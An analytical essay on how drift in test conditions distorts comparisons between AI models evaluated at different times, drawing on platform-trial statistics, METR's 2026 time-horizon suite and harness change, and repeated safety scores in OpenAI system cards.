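A one-point change is larger in log-odds near 0% or 100% than near 50%. So when everyone gains 5 points, the bridge that starts at 81% drifts too much in log-odds, and the one that starts at 48% drifts too little. The same change in conditions therefore makes the new treatment look worse than it is with one bridge and better with the other.

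At the simulated sample sizes, these errors are small. If the groups drift by equal points, the false-positive formula gives a rate of about 2.0% with the 81% bridge and 2.9% with the 48% bridge. If they drift by equal ratios, it gives 1.7% and 3.5%. The simulated rates above 10% require a much larger mismatch. By the same approximate calculation, the harmful bridge would have to fall from 48% to about 41% while the control rose to 75%.

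Attack success rates are often far lower than these response rates, and the choice of scale matters much more at low rates. Suppose the reference model starts at 10% and the bridge model at 2%, and a new harness adds 2 points to both, raising them to 12% and 4%. In log-odds, the bridge model's drift is more than three times the reference model's, because its odds have roughly doubled. If the reference model is unavailable, a logistic regression applies this doubling to the old 10% and estimates the new baseline at about 18.5%. A new model that scores 12% would then look much safer than the reference model, even though the two are equally safe.

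Adjusting by percentage points has the opposite problem. If the new harness doubles every model's odds, the reference model goes from 10% to about 18%, and the bridge model goes from 2% to about 4%. Adding the bridge model's 2-point rise to the reference model's old 10% gives a baseline of about 12%, so an equally safe new model that scores 18% causes a false alarm. An evaluator can reduce both risks by picking a bridge model whose old score was close to the reference model's, because when two models start from the same rate, drift that is equal on one scale is equal on the others.

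### The dispute in medicine

Medical statisticians knew about these risks before the simulations. In a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Lori Dodd, Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn warned about control groups that are not comparable. Dodd, of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, was the principal statistician for major trials of Ebola and Covid-19 treatments. *Not all Platform Trials are Created Equal* (Dodd, 2022) draws on trials run during outbreaks, where standard care can change quickly and concurrent controls matter most.

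The Covid-19 trials provide good examples. *The statistical design and analysis of pandemic platform trials* (Lindsell, Shotwell and colleagues, 2024) reviews 11 trial protocols in a US research programme. Hospital admission was a natural measure of treatment failure, but when beds ran short, hospitals might admit only the sickest patients. Standard care also changed. Researchers planned one trial with the antiviral remdesivir as standard care, but before it started, another trial found that the steroid dexamethasone helped. By the end, nearly as many patients had received dexamethasone as remdesivir alone.

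These examples show that drift can be large, but the adjustment fails only when drift is also unequal across groups. That could easily happen here. If the bridge treatment worked by reducing inflammation, it might add little once most patients were getting a steroid, so its group would improve less than the control group. Bofill Roig and colleagues give the example of vaccine trials, where protection can depend on which variant of the virus is spreading. In AI safety testing, an attack that works only on some models is a close parallel. They also mention outcome scales with a ceiling, where a group already near the top has little room to rise.

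Unequal drift has also turned up in a real trial, the long-running prostate cancer study STAMPEDE. Its estimated treatment effects differed substantially between concurrent and non-concurrent controls, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they were equal. Bofill Roig and colleagues, who discuss these results in a commentary on two related methods, warn that most trials are too small to detect such differences unless the differences are very large. They suggest that concurrent controls may be more reliable when knowledge of the disease can't justify assuming equal drift.

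Regulators have mostly favored caution. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 European and American guidelines, most of them about historical or external controls in general. Thirty raised the concern that the groups might not be comparable, and 16 mentioned bias. Twelve accepted such controls for rare diseases, where there may be too few patients for a better control group.

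*Use of Non-concurrent Common Control in Master Protocols in Oncology Trials* (Sridhara, Marchenko and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar split at a 2020 forum of regulators, academics and drug companies. Some industry panelists favored models that estimate drift from all the treatments. Regulators wanted compelling evidence that patients and controls had not changed, or an explanation if they had. The panel thought regulators were unlikely to accept a claim based on non-concurrent controls in a large confirmatory trial of a treatment for a common disease.

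The forum also discussed checking for drift first and pooling old and new controls only if the check found none. This works when drift is absent or large enough to detect easily, but the check can miss moderate drift, which leads to extra false positives. Another concern was that people who already know the old controls' results might use them only when it helps their case. AI evaluators nearly always know the old baseline before they test a new model, so they have good reason to choose the method in advance.

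The FDA, the US drug regulator, revised its draft guidance in June 2026. According to PharmTech (2026), the draft recommends concurrent controls for the main comparison and warns that older controls may leave some bias even if they add precision. Control patients must also have been eligible for the new treatment. Even concurrent controls can give misleading results if the share of patients on each treatment changes during the trial. The FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026) gives the example of early patients being more likely both to do well and to get the drug, and suggests analysing each period separately as one solution.

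Supporters of old controls think that regulators can be too strict. Kert Viele, a co-author of the simulation study, works at Berry Consultants, a firm that designs adaptive trials. The firm's *Comments on the Draft FDA Master Protocol Guidance* argues that it is hard to justify rejecting old (non-concurrent) controls while accepting meta-analyses, which combine results from separate trials, because old controls in a platform trial at least come from the same trial and nearly the same time. Viele (2026), in *The Revised FDA Draft Guidance on Master Protocols*, reads the new draft as not ruling them out. Viele considers it more plausible that differences between treatments stay constant over time than that there is no drift at all. Even so, Viele sees old controls as an addition to concurrent ones and almost never as a reason to recruit fewer.

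The calculations above support Bofill Roig and colleagues' case for adjustment in small trials, as long as the drift gap is small. For automated safety tests, where thousands of runs are easy to collect, they support Dodd's position.

Bofill Roig and colleagues want researchers who use old controls in their main analysis to report a second analysis with concurrent controls only, whatever the size of the trial. The difference between the two results equals ϱ times the observed drift gap, so it directly estimates the bias. This estimate is very noisy in a small trial. With the simulated sample sizes, its standard error is about 0.045, so a bias of 0.025 would be indistinguishable from noise. The check is still worth making because it needs no new data and can reveal a gap as large as the one between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

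## METR's change of tasks and harness in January 2026

In the simulations, the researchers set each group's drift, but in real evaluations it is usually unknown because few evaluators run the same models under both old and new conditions. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, did so in January 2026, when it changed its task suite and harness at the same time. Its announcement, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives results for enough models to check whether they drifted alike. These tests involve no attackers, so the drift came from the tasks, the software and chance.

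### What a time horizon measures

METR summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled human needs to do it, not how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human times, it mostly uses expert estimates.

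Each model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β·(log h − log t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. Each model has its own h and β.

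A time horizon measures capability, but people use it to judge the risks of AI systems that act on their own. A comparison that understates a new model's lead over an older one is therefore falsely reassuring, and one that overstates it raises a false alarm.

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, so additive drift on that scale multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor.

### What changed in version 1.1

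The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. METR changed the estimated human time for 26 of the revised tasks, which can move a model's time horizon even if the model behaves exactly as before.

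The harness changed from Vivaria, which METR built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had an old estimate. Some were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR also skipped models that were far behind the best of their time, since they were unlikely to affect the trend. (That last reason is a mild case of choosing which old models to re-run by how well they scored.)

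An early GPT-4 and o1-preview ran on the new tasks under Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew the two models, so Version 1.1 contains results from both harnesses.

### The harness on its own

To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks under both harnesses. The horizons below are in minutes, and the last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new horizon to the old one.

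| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change | Log change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% | −0.43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% | +0.05 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% | −0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% | +0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% | −0.07 |

The average log change is −0.07, a fall of about 6%. The standard deviation is about 0.27, so a typical model's change differs from the average by a factor of about 1.3. A step-function adjustment would correct for the average fall but not for the variation between models. An adjustment based on a single bridge model could be much less accurate. If Sonnet 4.5 had been unavailable for retesting and GPT-4o had been the bridge, Sonnet 4.5's corrected horizon would have been 80 minutes, less than half the 164 minutes that METR measured.

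Some of this variation is chance, because a model's results vary from run to run. METR names this run noise and the new suite as the two main causes of the changes in its estimates. The noise may not be very large, since Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time. Running each model twice under the same harness would show how much of the 0.27 comes from noise.

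METR had a better test than comparing horizons. For each model, it compared the two harnesses' scores on every task and checked whether the average difference was larger than chance would explain. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to their prompts and tools.

Sonnet 4.5's horizon moved by 34% with no significant difference in its scores, while o3's moved by only 17% with a significant difference. This is probably because the horizon depends on where a fitted curve crosses 50%, and a few long tasks can shift that point a lot. The paired test compares scores on every task, so it detects small differences that are consistent across the suite. To find out whether a harness matters, an evaluator should compare scores task by task before looking at any summary figure.

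The harness could have had the same small effect on all five models, even though the difference was significant for only two of them. METR also tested the effect by task instead of by model. Scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31, but only three of the differences were significant. With five models per task, this test could detect only very large effects.

METR ran three of the models on the new suite under both harnesses as well, so for them all four combinations are available.

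| Suite and harness | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite, Vivaria | 9.2 | 56 | 94 |
| Old suite, Inspect | 6.0 | 59 | 78 |
| New suite, Vivaria | 6 | 56 | 116 |
| New suite, Inspect | 5 | 57 | 119 |

On the new suite, the harness made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3. The change of harness had lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks, but it raised it by 3% on the new ones. Either most of the fall was noise, or Vivaria suited o3 only on some of the tasks that METR later replaced. In either case, a correction for the harness measured on one suite may not hold on another.

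METR concludes that the change of harness explains a relatively small share of the changes in version 1.1. This looks right for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is less clear for GPT-4o, because switching to the new harness on the old tasks cut its horizon by about a third, as much as switching to the new task suite did under Vivaria.

### The suite change

The next table shows the seven models for which METR's announcement lists both an old and a new estimate, in minutes. The changes are METR's figures, and most of them reflect both the new task suite and the new harness.

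| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The figures for the two versions of GPT-4 fell, and those for the newer models all rose. A step-function adjustment based on all seven models would give a common fall of about 4% and leave the old figures almost unchanged, even though the true changes range from −57% to +55%.

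If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 1106, and GPT-5 were the only bridge between the old and new setups, the correction would have increased the error. GPT-5's time horizon grew by a factor of 1.55, so the corrected horizon for GPT-4 1106 would be 8.5 × 1.55, or about 13.2 minutes. That is about 3.7 times METR's new estimate of 3.6 minutes, whereas the uncorrected figure of 8.5 minutes is only 2.4 times the new estimate. The correction fails here because GPT-5's horizon rose under the new setup while GPT-4 1106's fell.

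A bridge model of similar ability gives a more accurate correction. With GPT-4 0314 as the bridge, the corrected figure for GPT-4 1106 is 5.5 minutes, which is still about 50% too high. GPT-4 0314 was one of the two models that stayed on Vivaria, so the new harness did not cause the 35% fall in its time horizon.

At longer time horizons, different bridge models at least give corrections in the same direction. METR's table has no new estimate for Grok 4, whose old horizon was 109 minutes. The nearest re-estimated models are Opus 4, o3 and GPT-5, and using them as bridges gives corrected Grok 4 horizons of 128, 140 and 169 minutes, respectively. All three suggest that the old figure is too low for the new suite, but reporting only one would hide a good deal of uncertainty.

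Changing the task suite alone is enough to shift models' horizons by different amounts. With the Vivaria harness, the new suite lowered GPT-4o's horizon by about 35% and raised o3's by 23%. Because a horizon relates a model's success to task length, adding long tasks would have left the horizons about the same if the new tasks had been exactly as hard for their length as the old ones.

Suppose instead that a task of length t in the new suite is as hard for a model as an old task of length c × t. A model with an old horizon of h then has a new horizon of h/c. If c is the same for tasks of every length, all horizons shift by the same factor and any bridge gives the right correction. If c varies with length, the shift depends on the model's horizon. METR's figures imply a c of about 2.4 for tasks of a few minutes, near GPT-4 1106's horizon, and about 0.64 for tasks of three to four hours, near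 GPT-5's. The new suite's short tasks are therefore harder for their length than the old suite's, and its long tasks are easier, although noise and the harness account for part of this. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed the 228 tasks with a flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 human minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. They conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An adjustment on the log scale treats a 57% fall the same at any horizon, but both GPT-4 horizons lie in or near the flat stretch, where such a fall may reflect a smaller change in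 ability than it would at two hours.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of METR's suite is public, and in March 2026 METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10% or less, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. The model had done especially well on a few long optimisation tasks that were public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. METR used the same runs both times, so neither the harness nor run noise can explain the drop. An evaluator who used another model as the bridge would have missed nearly all of this drop.

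### Old estimates in a new trend

METR's best-known result is the time it takes for the best models' horizon to double. If a change of conditions multiplies every horizon by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but the doubling time stays the same. This is why some large errors do not distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but none of the variations in that analysis moved the doubling time by even 10%.

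The move to version 1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR calls this 20% faster. More precisely, the doubling time is 21% shorter, so doublings come 26% more often. Time horizons grow about 4.6-fold a year at the old rate and about 6.9-fold at the new one.

The two figures come from slightly different sets of models, but this doesn't explain the gap between them. A straight-line fit to the seven models in the table, using their release dates, gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old estimates and 138 days with the new ones, which is again 21% shorter. The same models appear to have improved faster because the tasks changed.

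METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so for the longer trend since 2019 it combined their old estimates, without adjustment, with the new estimates for later models. The doubling time of this hybrid trend is 196 days, the same as before. The method favors an unchanged result because the earliest models, which are far from the others in time, strongly influence the slope, and their estimates stayed the same.

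The same join can be applied to the seven models. If the two GPT-4s keep their old estimates and the other five get their new ones, the fitted doubling time is 163 days, compared with 138 days when all seven get new estimates. Keeping the old scores for those two models removes nearly 70% of the change in doubling time that the full update produces.

The error in the hybrid trend depends on how much the new suite would have changed the three missing models' horizons. If their horizons had halved, as GPT-4's roughly did, the doubling time would be roughly 180 days. The change may have been much smaller, because all 73 new tasks came from HCAST, one of METR's sets of longer tasks, and the earliest models can do only very short ones. Adding tasks that GPT-2 would fail anyway would hardly change its horizon. The hybrid is therefore a reasonable guess, but the unchanged doubling time of 196 days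 is not evidence that the new suite had no effect on the trend.

METR could also have used the old results on only the tasks that did not change. By subtraction, there are 115 of these among the 228, although METR revised the human time for 13 of them. Old runs on these tasks are still valid apart from the harness, even if the model no longer exists. Horizons calculated from the 115 tasks alone would be less precise, but they would compare a withdrawn model and a new one on the same tasks.

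### What the confidence intervals leave out

METR says the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. This is true of every model in the table except GPT-4 1106, one of the seven, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

METR calculates the intervals with a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from its own data and refitting the curve to each. It samples families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task. The interval shows how much a horizon might vary if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind. However, all the runs behind an interval come from one harness, so it doesn't show how the horizon would change with a different harness.

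When a model attempts the same tasks under both harnesses, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks mostly cancels out, leaving mainly run noise and the effect of the harness. An interval that includes that uncertainty is far too wide for this comparison, and METR acknowledges that its intervals overstate the variation between runs.

GPT-4o's interval under Vivaria ran from 4.2 to 18.1 minutes, so its horizon would have had to fall by more than half or nearly double to land outside it. GPT-4o's horizon fell by 35% and o3's by 17%, which left both inside their intervals. Yet METR's paired tests found significant differences in exactly these two models. Opus 4.5's interval, from 104 to 1,285 minutes, was so wide that a harness could have cut its horizon by 60% without this method detecting it.

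Checking one model at a time also hides patterns across models. If a new harness shortened every horizon by 30%, all five models would stay within their intervals, but a new model compared with an old baseline would look 30% less capable than it is. In version 1.1, the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose. Most of these shifts were unremarkable individually, but together they shortened the doubling time by a fifth.

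The new doubling time of 131 days, down from 165, is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval describes the spread expected from an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) counts 155 tasks and 1,707 runs that the two releases share. Because of this overlap, chance should have produced a smaller difference than the interval allows, so the shift is more surprising than its position inside the interval suggests.

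METR had good reason to change the suite. The old one had so few long tasks that the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and the new one reduced this to 2.3 times. METR considers the new suite better and accepts a slight change in the quantity it measures. That is reasonable for measuring what the latest models can do, but the change has a larger effect on comparisons with old models. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of GPT-4 1106 in version 1.0 and 59 times in version 1.1.

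### The analysis code drifted too

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the program that fits the curves. The program was supposed to find the values of h and β that best fit the data, but it also penalised large values of β (a technique called regularisation), which made every curve too shallow. METR made the penalty negligible, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

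The penalty was the same for every model, but its effect depended on how strong the model was. Suppose a strong model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, and the data determine that point precisely. If β is 1, the curve falls to 50% at four hours. If the penalty reduces β to 0.9, the curve is shallower and reaches 50% at about 4 hours 40 minutes, which is 17% longer. For a weak model that succeeds at 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 15 minutes to about 13. In METR's own results, the penalty generally lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. The horizon of a bridge model from the middle of the range would barely have changed, so testing one would not have revealed these shifts.

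Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. For Opus 4.5, the same page gives about 4.9 hours (294 minutes), based on the data file as of October 2026. The old suite's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, which still included the penalty. The January changes raised the estimate to 320 minutes, and it later fell to 294. Comparing only the 289 and the 294 could wrongly suggest that nothing had changed.

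This kind of drift is easy to remove, but only if the evaluator has stored individual results as well as final scores. METR had kept the results of every run, so it could refit all the curves without rerunning any model. Refitting works even for models that no longer exist, and it needs no bridge and no assumption of equal drift. Readers can still be misled if they compare figures published before the correction with figures published after it.

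More such changes may come. METR tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. The curve that best predicted results on unseen tasks had the same slope for all models. If METR adopted it, it would have to recalculate every old figure again.

### Changes since January

METR's time-horizons page still listed version 1.1 as current after its update of 8 May 2026, which added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In that update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. The suite had already come close to its limit in March. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). When a model succeeds at nearly every task, its measured horizon depends on only a few of them, and correcting for drift cannot supply the missing information.

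The page also shows that the move to Inspect did not give every model the same harness. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks and then chooses the software around it, which may be a simple general-purpose loop or a developer's own product, such as Claude Code or Codex. This is sensible for finding out how much each model can do. But the step-function adjustment can't treat version 1.1 as a single period, because part of the harness changes from model to model.

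METR changed the test again on 20 November 2026. Its post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research, and its full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new test, models had to design evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of those evaluations useful. The earlier suites relied on automatic scoring, so this test changed the grader as well as the task.

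## OpenAI's repeated safety benchmarks, December 2025 to May 2026

METR re-tested its older models once, when it changed its test suite. OpenAI does something similar at almost every release. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show the new model's scores next to those of a few older ones. GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant, two versions of the fast model behind everyday ChatGPT conversations, appear in three cards over five months. Readers can check how much each model's scores change between cards, and whether the two models' scores change together.

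### The Production Benchmarks

The main suite, the Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations that represent hard cases from real use. OpenAI introduced it because its models were close to full marks on the previous suite. Each category, such as hate or self-harm, has its own conversations, and the score is the share of outputs that do not break OpenAI's policy. A higher score is better, unlike a higher attack success rate. Because the cases are deliberately difficult, a score of 90% does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong.

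The three OpenAI cards are the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), published with GPT-5.2; the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026); and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026). All scores below are percentages.

| Category | 5.1 Dec | 5.1 Mar | 5.1 May | 5.2 Dec | 5.2 Mar | 5.2 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, non-violent | 85.3 | 65.6 | 90.7 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
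| Illicit, violent | – | 96.2 | 92.1 | – | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Hate | 89.7 | 95.9 | 92.3 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| Harassment | 83.6 | – | merged | 77.0 | – | merged |
| Self-harm | 92.5 | 87.4 | 83.6 | 93.8 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| Gore (earlier "violence") | 93.8 | 88.9 | 84.4 | 94.6 | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| Sexual | 91.7 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 94.0 |
| Sexual, minors | 95.7 | – | 92.4 | 93.5 | – | 90.8 |
| Extremism | 98.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
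| Personal data | 100 | – | – | 100 | – | – |
| Biology | – | 100 | – | – | 100 | – |
| Mental health | 88.3 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Emotional reliance | 94.5 | 94.5 | 97.6 | 93.8 | 95.2 | 99.2 |
| Self-harm, simulated users | – | 84.5 | 84.2 | – | 92.0 | 97.6 |

The last three rows need some care because, in March, OpenAI began testing these topics with simulated users who react to the model's replies. It also now scores every reply instead of only the last one. The December figures for mental health and emotional reliance come from the older, fixed conversations.

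The cards also give scores on other tests, including HealthBench, a test of health advice. The May HealthBench figures in brackets are corrected for answer length.

| Test | 5.1 Dec | 5.1 Mar | 5.1 May | 5.2 Dec | 5.2 Mar | 5.2 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject jailbreaks | 97.6 | – | – | 87.8 | – | – |
| Prompt injection, connectors | 57.5 | – | 56.1 | 99.7 | – | 99.2 |
| Prompt injection, function calls | 90.2 | – | – | 92.9 | – | – |
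| Images, hate | 99.3 | – | 99.2 | 98.1 | – | 98.4 |
| Images, extremism | 99.6 | – | 99.6 | 98.6 | – | 98.6 |
| Images, self-harm | 96.0 | – | 99.2 | 97.9 | – | 99.1 |
| Images, erotic | 99.9 | – | 99.9 | 99.8 | – | 100 |
| Images, illicit | 99.2 | – | – | 99.6 | – | – |
| Images, attack planning | 100 | – | – | 100 | – | – |
| HealthBench | 48.2 | – | 50.8 (49.6) | 47.6 | 55.4 | 51.5 (50.6) |
| HealthBench Hard | 20.8 | – | 23.0 (21.6) | 17.2 | 26.8 | 23.5 (23.3) |
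| HealthBench Consensus | 94.9 | – | 95.3 (95.2) | 94.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 (94.9) |
| HealthBench Professional | – | – | 40.4 (37.6) | – | – | 38.3 (35.7) |

(GPT-5.2 Instant also has a single score for gender bias, 0.0093, in May.)

Many of these scores changed only slightly between cards, but GPT-5.1 Instant's score for non-violent illicit behaviour fell by 20 points between December and March and then rose by 25 by May. GPT-5.2 Instant's score did not drop in the same way, so the newer model went from 2.6 points behind in December to 17.6 ahead in March. In May it was 4.0 points ahead.

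Seven categories of the Production Benchmarks have scores from both December and May. GPT-5.1 Instant's scores changed by an average of 4.6 points in either direction, and GPT-5.2 Instant's by 5.9. The difference between the two models' changes averaged 4.3 points, almost as much as the changes themselves, which is initial evidence against a method that assumes equal drift.

According to the May card, OpenAI merged the hate and harassment categories because they overlapped, and renamed violence as gore. The merger alone cannot fully explain why the hate scores rose after December, because pooling two sets gives a score between the two, and both models' merged scores are higher than either of their December scores. Removing duplicates could push the result outside that range, but so could a new grader or a new policy. OpenAI says that only the name of the violence category changed, yet GPT-5.2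 Instant's score there fell by 18 points.

### Old names, new models

These movements may partly reflect model updates as well as drift, because all three cards use the "latest versions" of older models, which may differ from the versions at launch. The step-function adjustment gives each model one fixed level, so it would count the effect of an update as drift and apply it to every other model.

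Such updates can change a model's scores considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August update of ChatGPT's models, lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant in separate columns. On gore, the original version scored 60.4%, the May update 79.7% and the June update 82.7%. On sexual content, the scores were 83.6%, 98.9% and 97.0%. The new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.5% on gore, much better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant but significantly worse than the June update.

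Other scores stayed the same, apparently because OpenAI copied them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports the same GPT-5.1 Instant scores as the December card in ten of the eleven categories, on StrongReject and on all six image tests. The eleventh category, self-harm, was two categories in November, and its December score lies between their two scores. Several of GPT-5.1 Thinking's scores changed, so OpenAI probably retested that model but reused the Instant scores. If so, the December card compares GPT-5.2 Instant with a non-concurrent baseline, although it lists the two models' scores side by side.

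The Production Benchmarks show no sign of wholesale copying after December. GPT-5.1 Instant's emotional reliance score of 94.5% does reappear in March, under the new test with simulated users, but this could be a coincidence.

Dated model versions give a cleaner measure of drift. OpenAI's October *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 Instant, and both appear again in the November card. Between the two cards, their scores on personal data rose almost equally, by 9.0 and 9.2 points. On emotional reliance, the August version rose from 50.7% to 68.8%, but the October version rose only from 97.6% to 98.6%.

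The second pair looks like a bad failure of equal drift, but the scale is partly to blame, since a model at 97.6% has almost no room to rise. The August version's failure rate fell by 37% and the October version's by 42%. Adding a constant to the logarithm of the failure rate would have corrected both scores fairly well. (It would not rescue every category. On extremism, one version went down and the other up.)

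### Trying the adjustment on GPT-5.3 Instant

GPT-5.3 Instant, the reference model in the May card, also has scores from March. Its May scores can therefore be estimated as if OpenAI had withdrawn it after March, using GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant as bridge models, and the estimates can be compared with the real scores. The third column below gives each estimate, which is the March score plus the average change of the two bridge models.

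| Category | 5.3 Instant, March | Adjusted | 5.3 Instant, May | 5.5 Instant, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, violent | 92.6 | 90.3 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| Illicit, non-violent | 92.1 | 110.4 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
| Hate | 86.8 | 85.1 | 90.4 | 82.7 |
| Self-harm | 89.5 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| Gore | 78.1 | 71.6 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Sexual | 86.6 | 87.4 | 85.7 | 80.6 |
| Extremism | 98.1 | 98.2 | 100 | 94.3 |

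The March scores are off by 2.4 points on average, and the adjusted scores by 6.3. One of the adjusted scores is above 100%, which is impossible. Making the adjustment in log-odds lowers it to 98.0%, which is still 5 points too high.

The most worrying result is for gore, where GPT-5.5 Instant scored 16 points below GPT-5.3 Instant, the largest regression in the table. An evaluator who relied on the adjustment would have missed it. Both bridge models' scores fell between March and May, so the adjustment lowers the baseline to 71.6%, close to GPT-5.5 Instant's 70.3%, but GPT-5.3 Instant's score had risen.

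The same exercise works much better between May and August. With GPT-5.3 Instant as the bridge for the original GPT-5.5 Instant, adjustment reduces the average error across eight categories from 4.9 points to 2.3. In five of the categories, the two models' score changes were within a point of each other. The improvement may be because the August card lists the updates of GPT-5.5 Instant separately, so the score given for the original version is not that of a later update. The largest error was in the hate category, where both models reached 100% from scores almost 8 points apart, so the same shift in points could not fit both.

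### The recomputed HealthBench scores

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own marking scheme. In May, OpenAI switched to an updated implementation and recomputed older models' scores. It also began adjusting scores for length, because longer answers have more chances to earn marks. On the main test, the adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged. Scores fall by 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that length and rise at the same rate below it.

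GPT-5.3 Instant scored 54.1 in March, but its recomputed score was 47.9, or 49.6 after the length correction. Comparing GPT-5.5 Instant's uncorrected 50.9 with the March score would show a fall of 3.2 points, while comparing it with the recomputed 47.9 shows a rise of 3.0. The bridge model, GPT-5.2 Instant, fell by 3.9 points. Subtracting that from GPT-5.3 Instant's March score would give a baseline of 50.2, which would at least put the two models in the right order.

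GPT-5.3 Instant's average answer fell from 2,140 characters in March to 1,724 in May, while GPT-5.2 Instant's length hardly changed. A new way of scoring does not shorten answers, so either the model or the settings OpenAI used to run it must also have changed.

The August card exactly repeats the May HealthBench scores and answer lengths for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. Repeating them is fine if nothing about the test has changed, but only OpenAI can know whether anything has.

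### Tests built from old failures

Running both models on the same day removes drift, but it doesn't make the choice of test cases fair. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. It did not choose those cases based on a later model's failures, so the later model has an advantage even if it is no safer.

Suppose two models each fail in 1,000 out of 10,000 conversations, and 400 of those conversations are the same for both. If an evaluator builds a test from the old model's 1,000 failures and each model's answers don't vary between runs, the old model scores 0% and the new one 60%, even though they are equally safe on the full set. Real answers do vary, and OpenAI drew on the failures of several models, so the effect in its benchmarks must be smaller.

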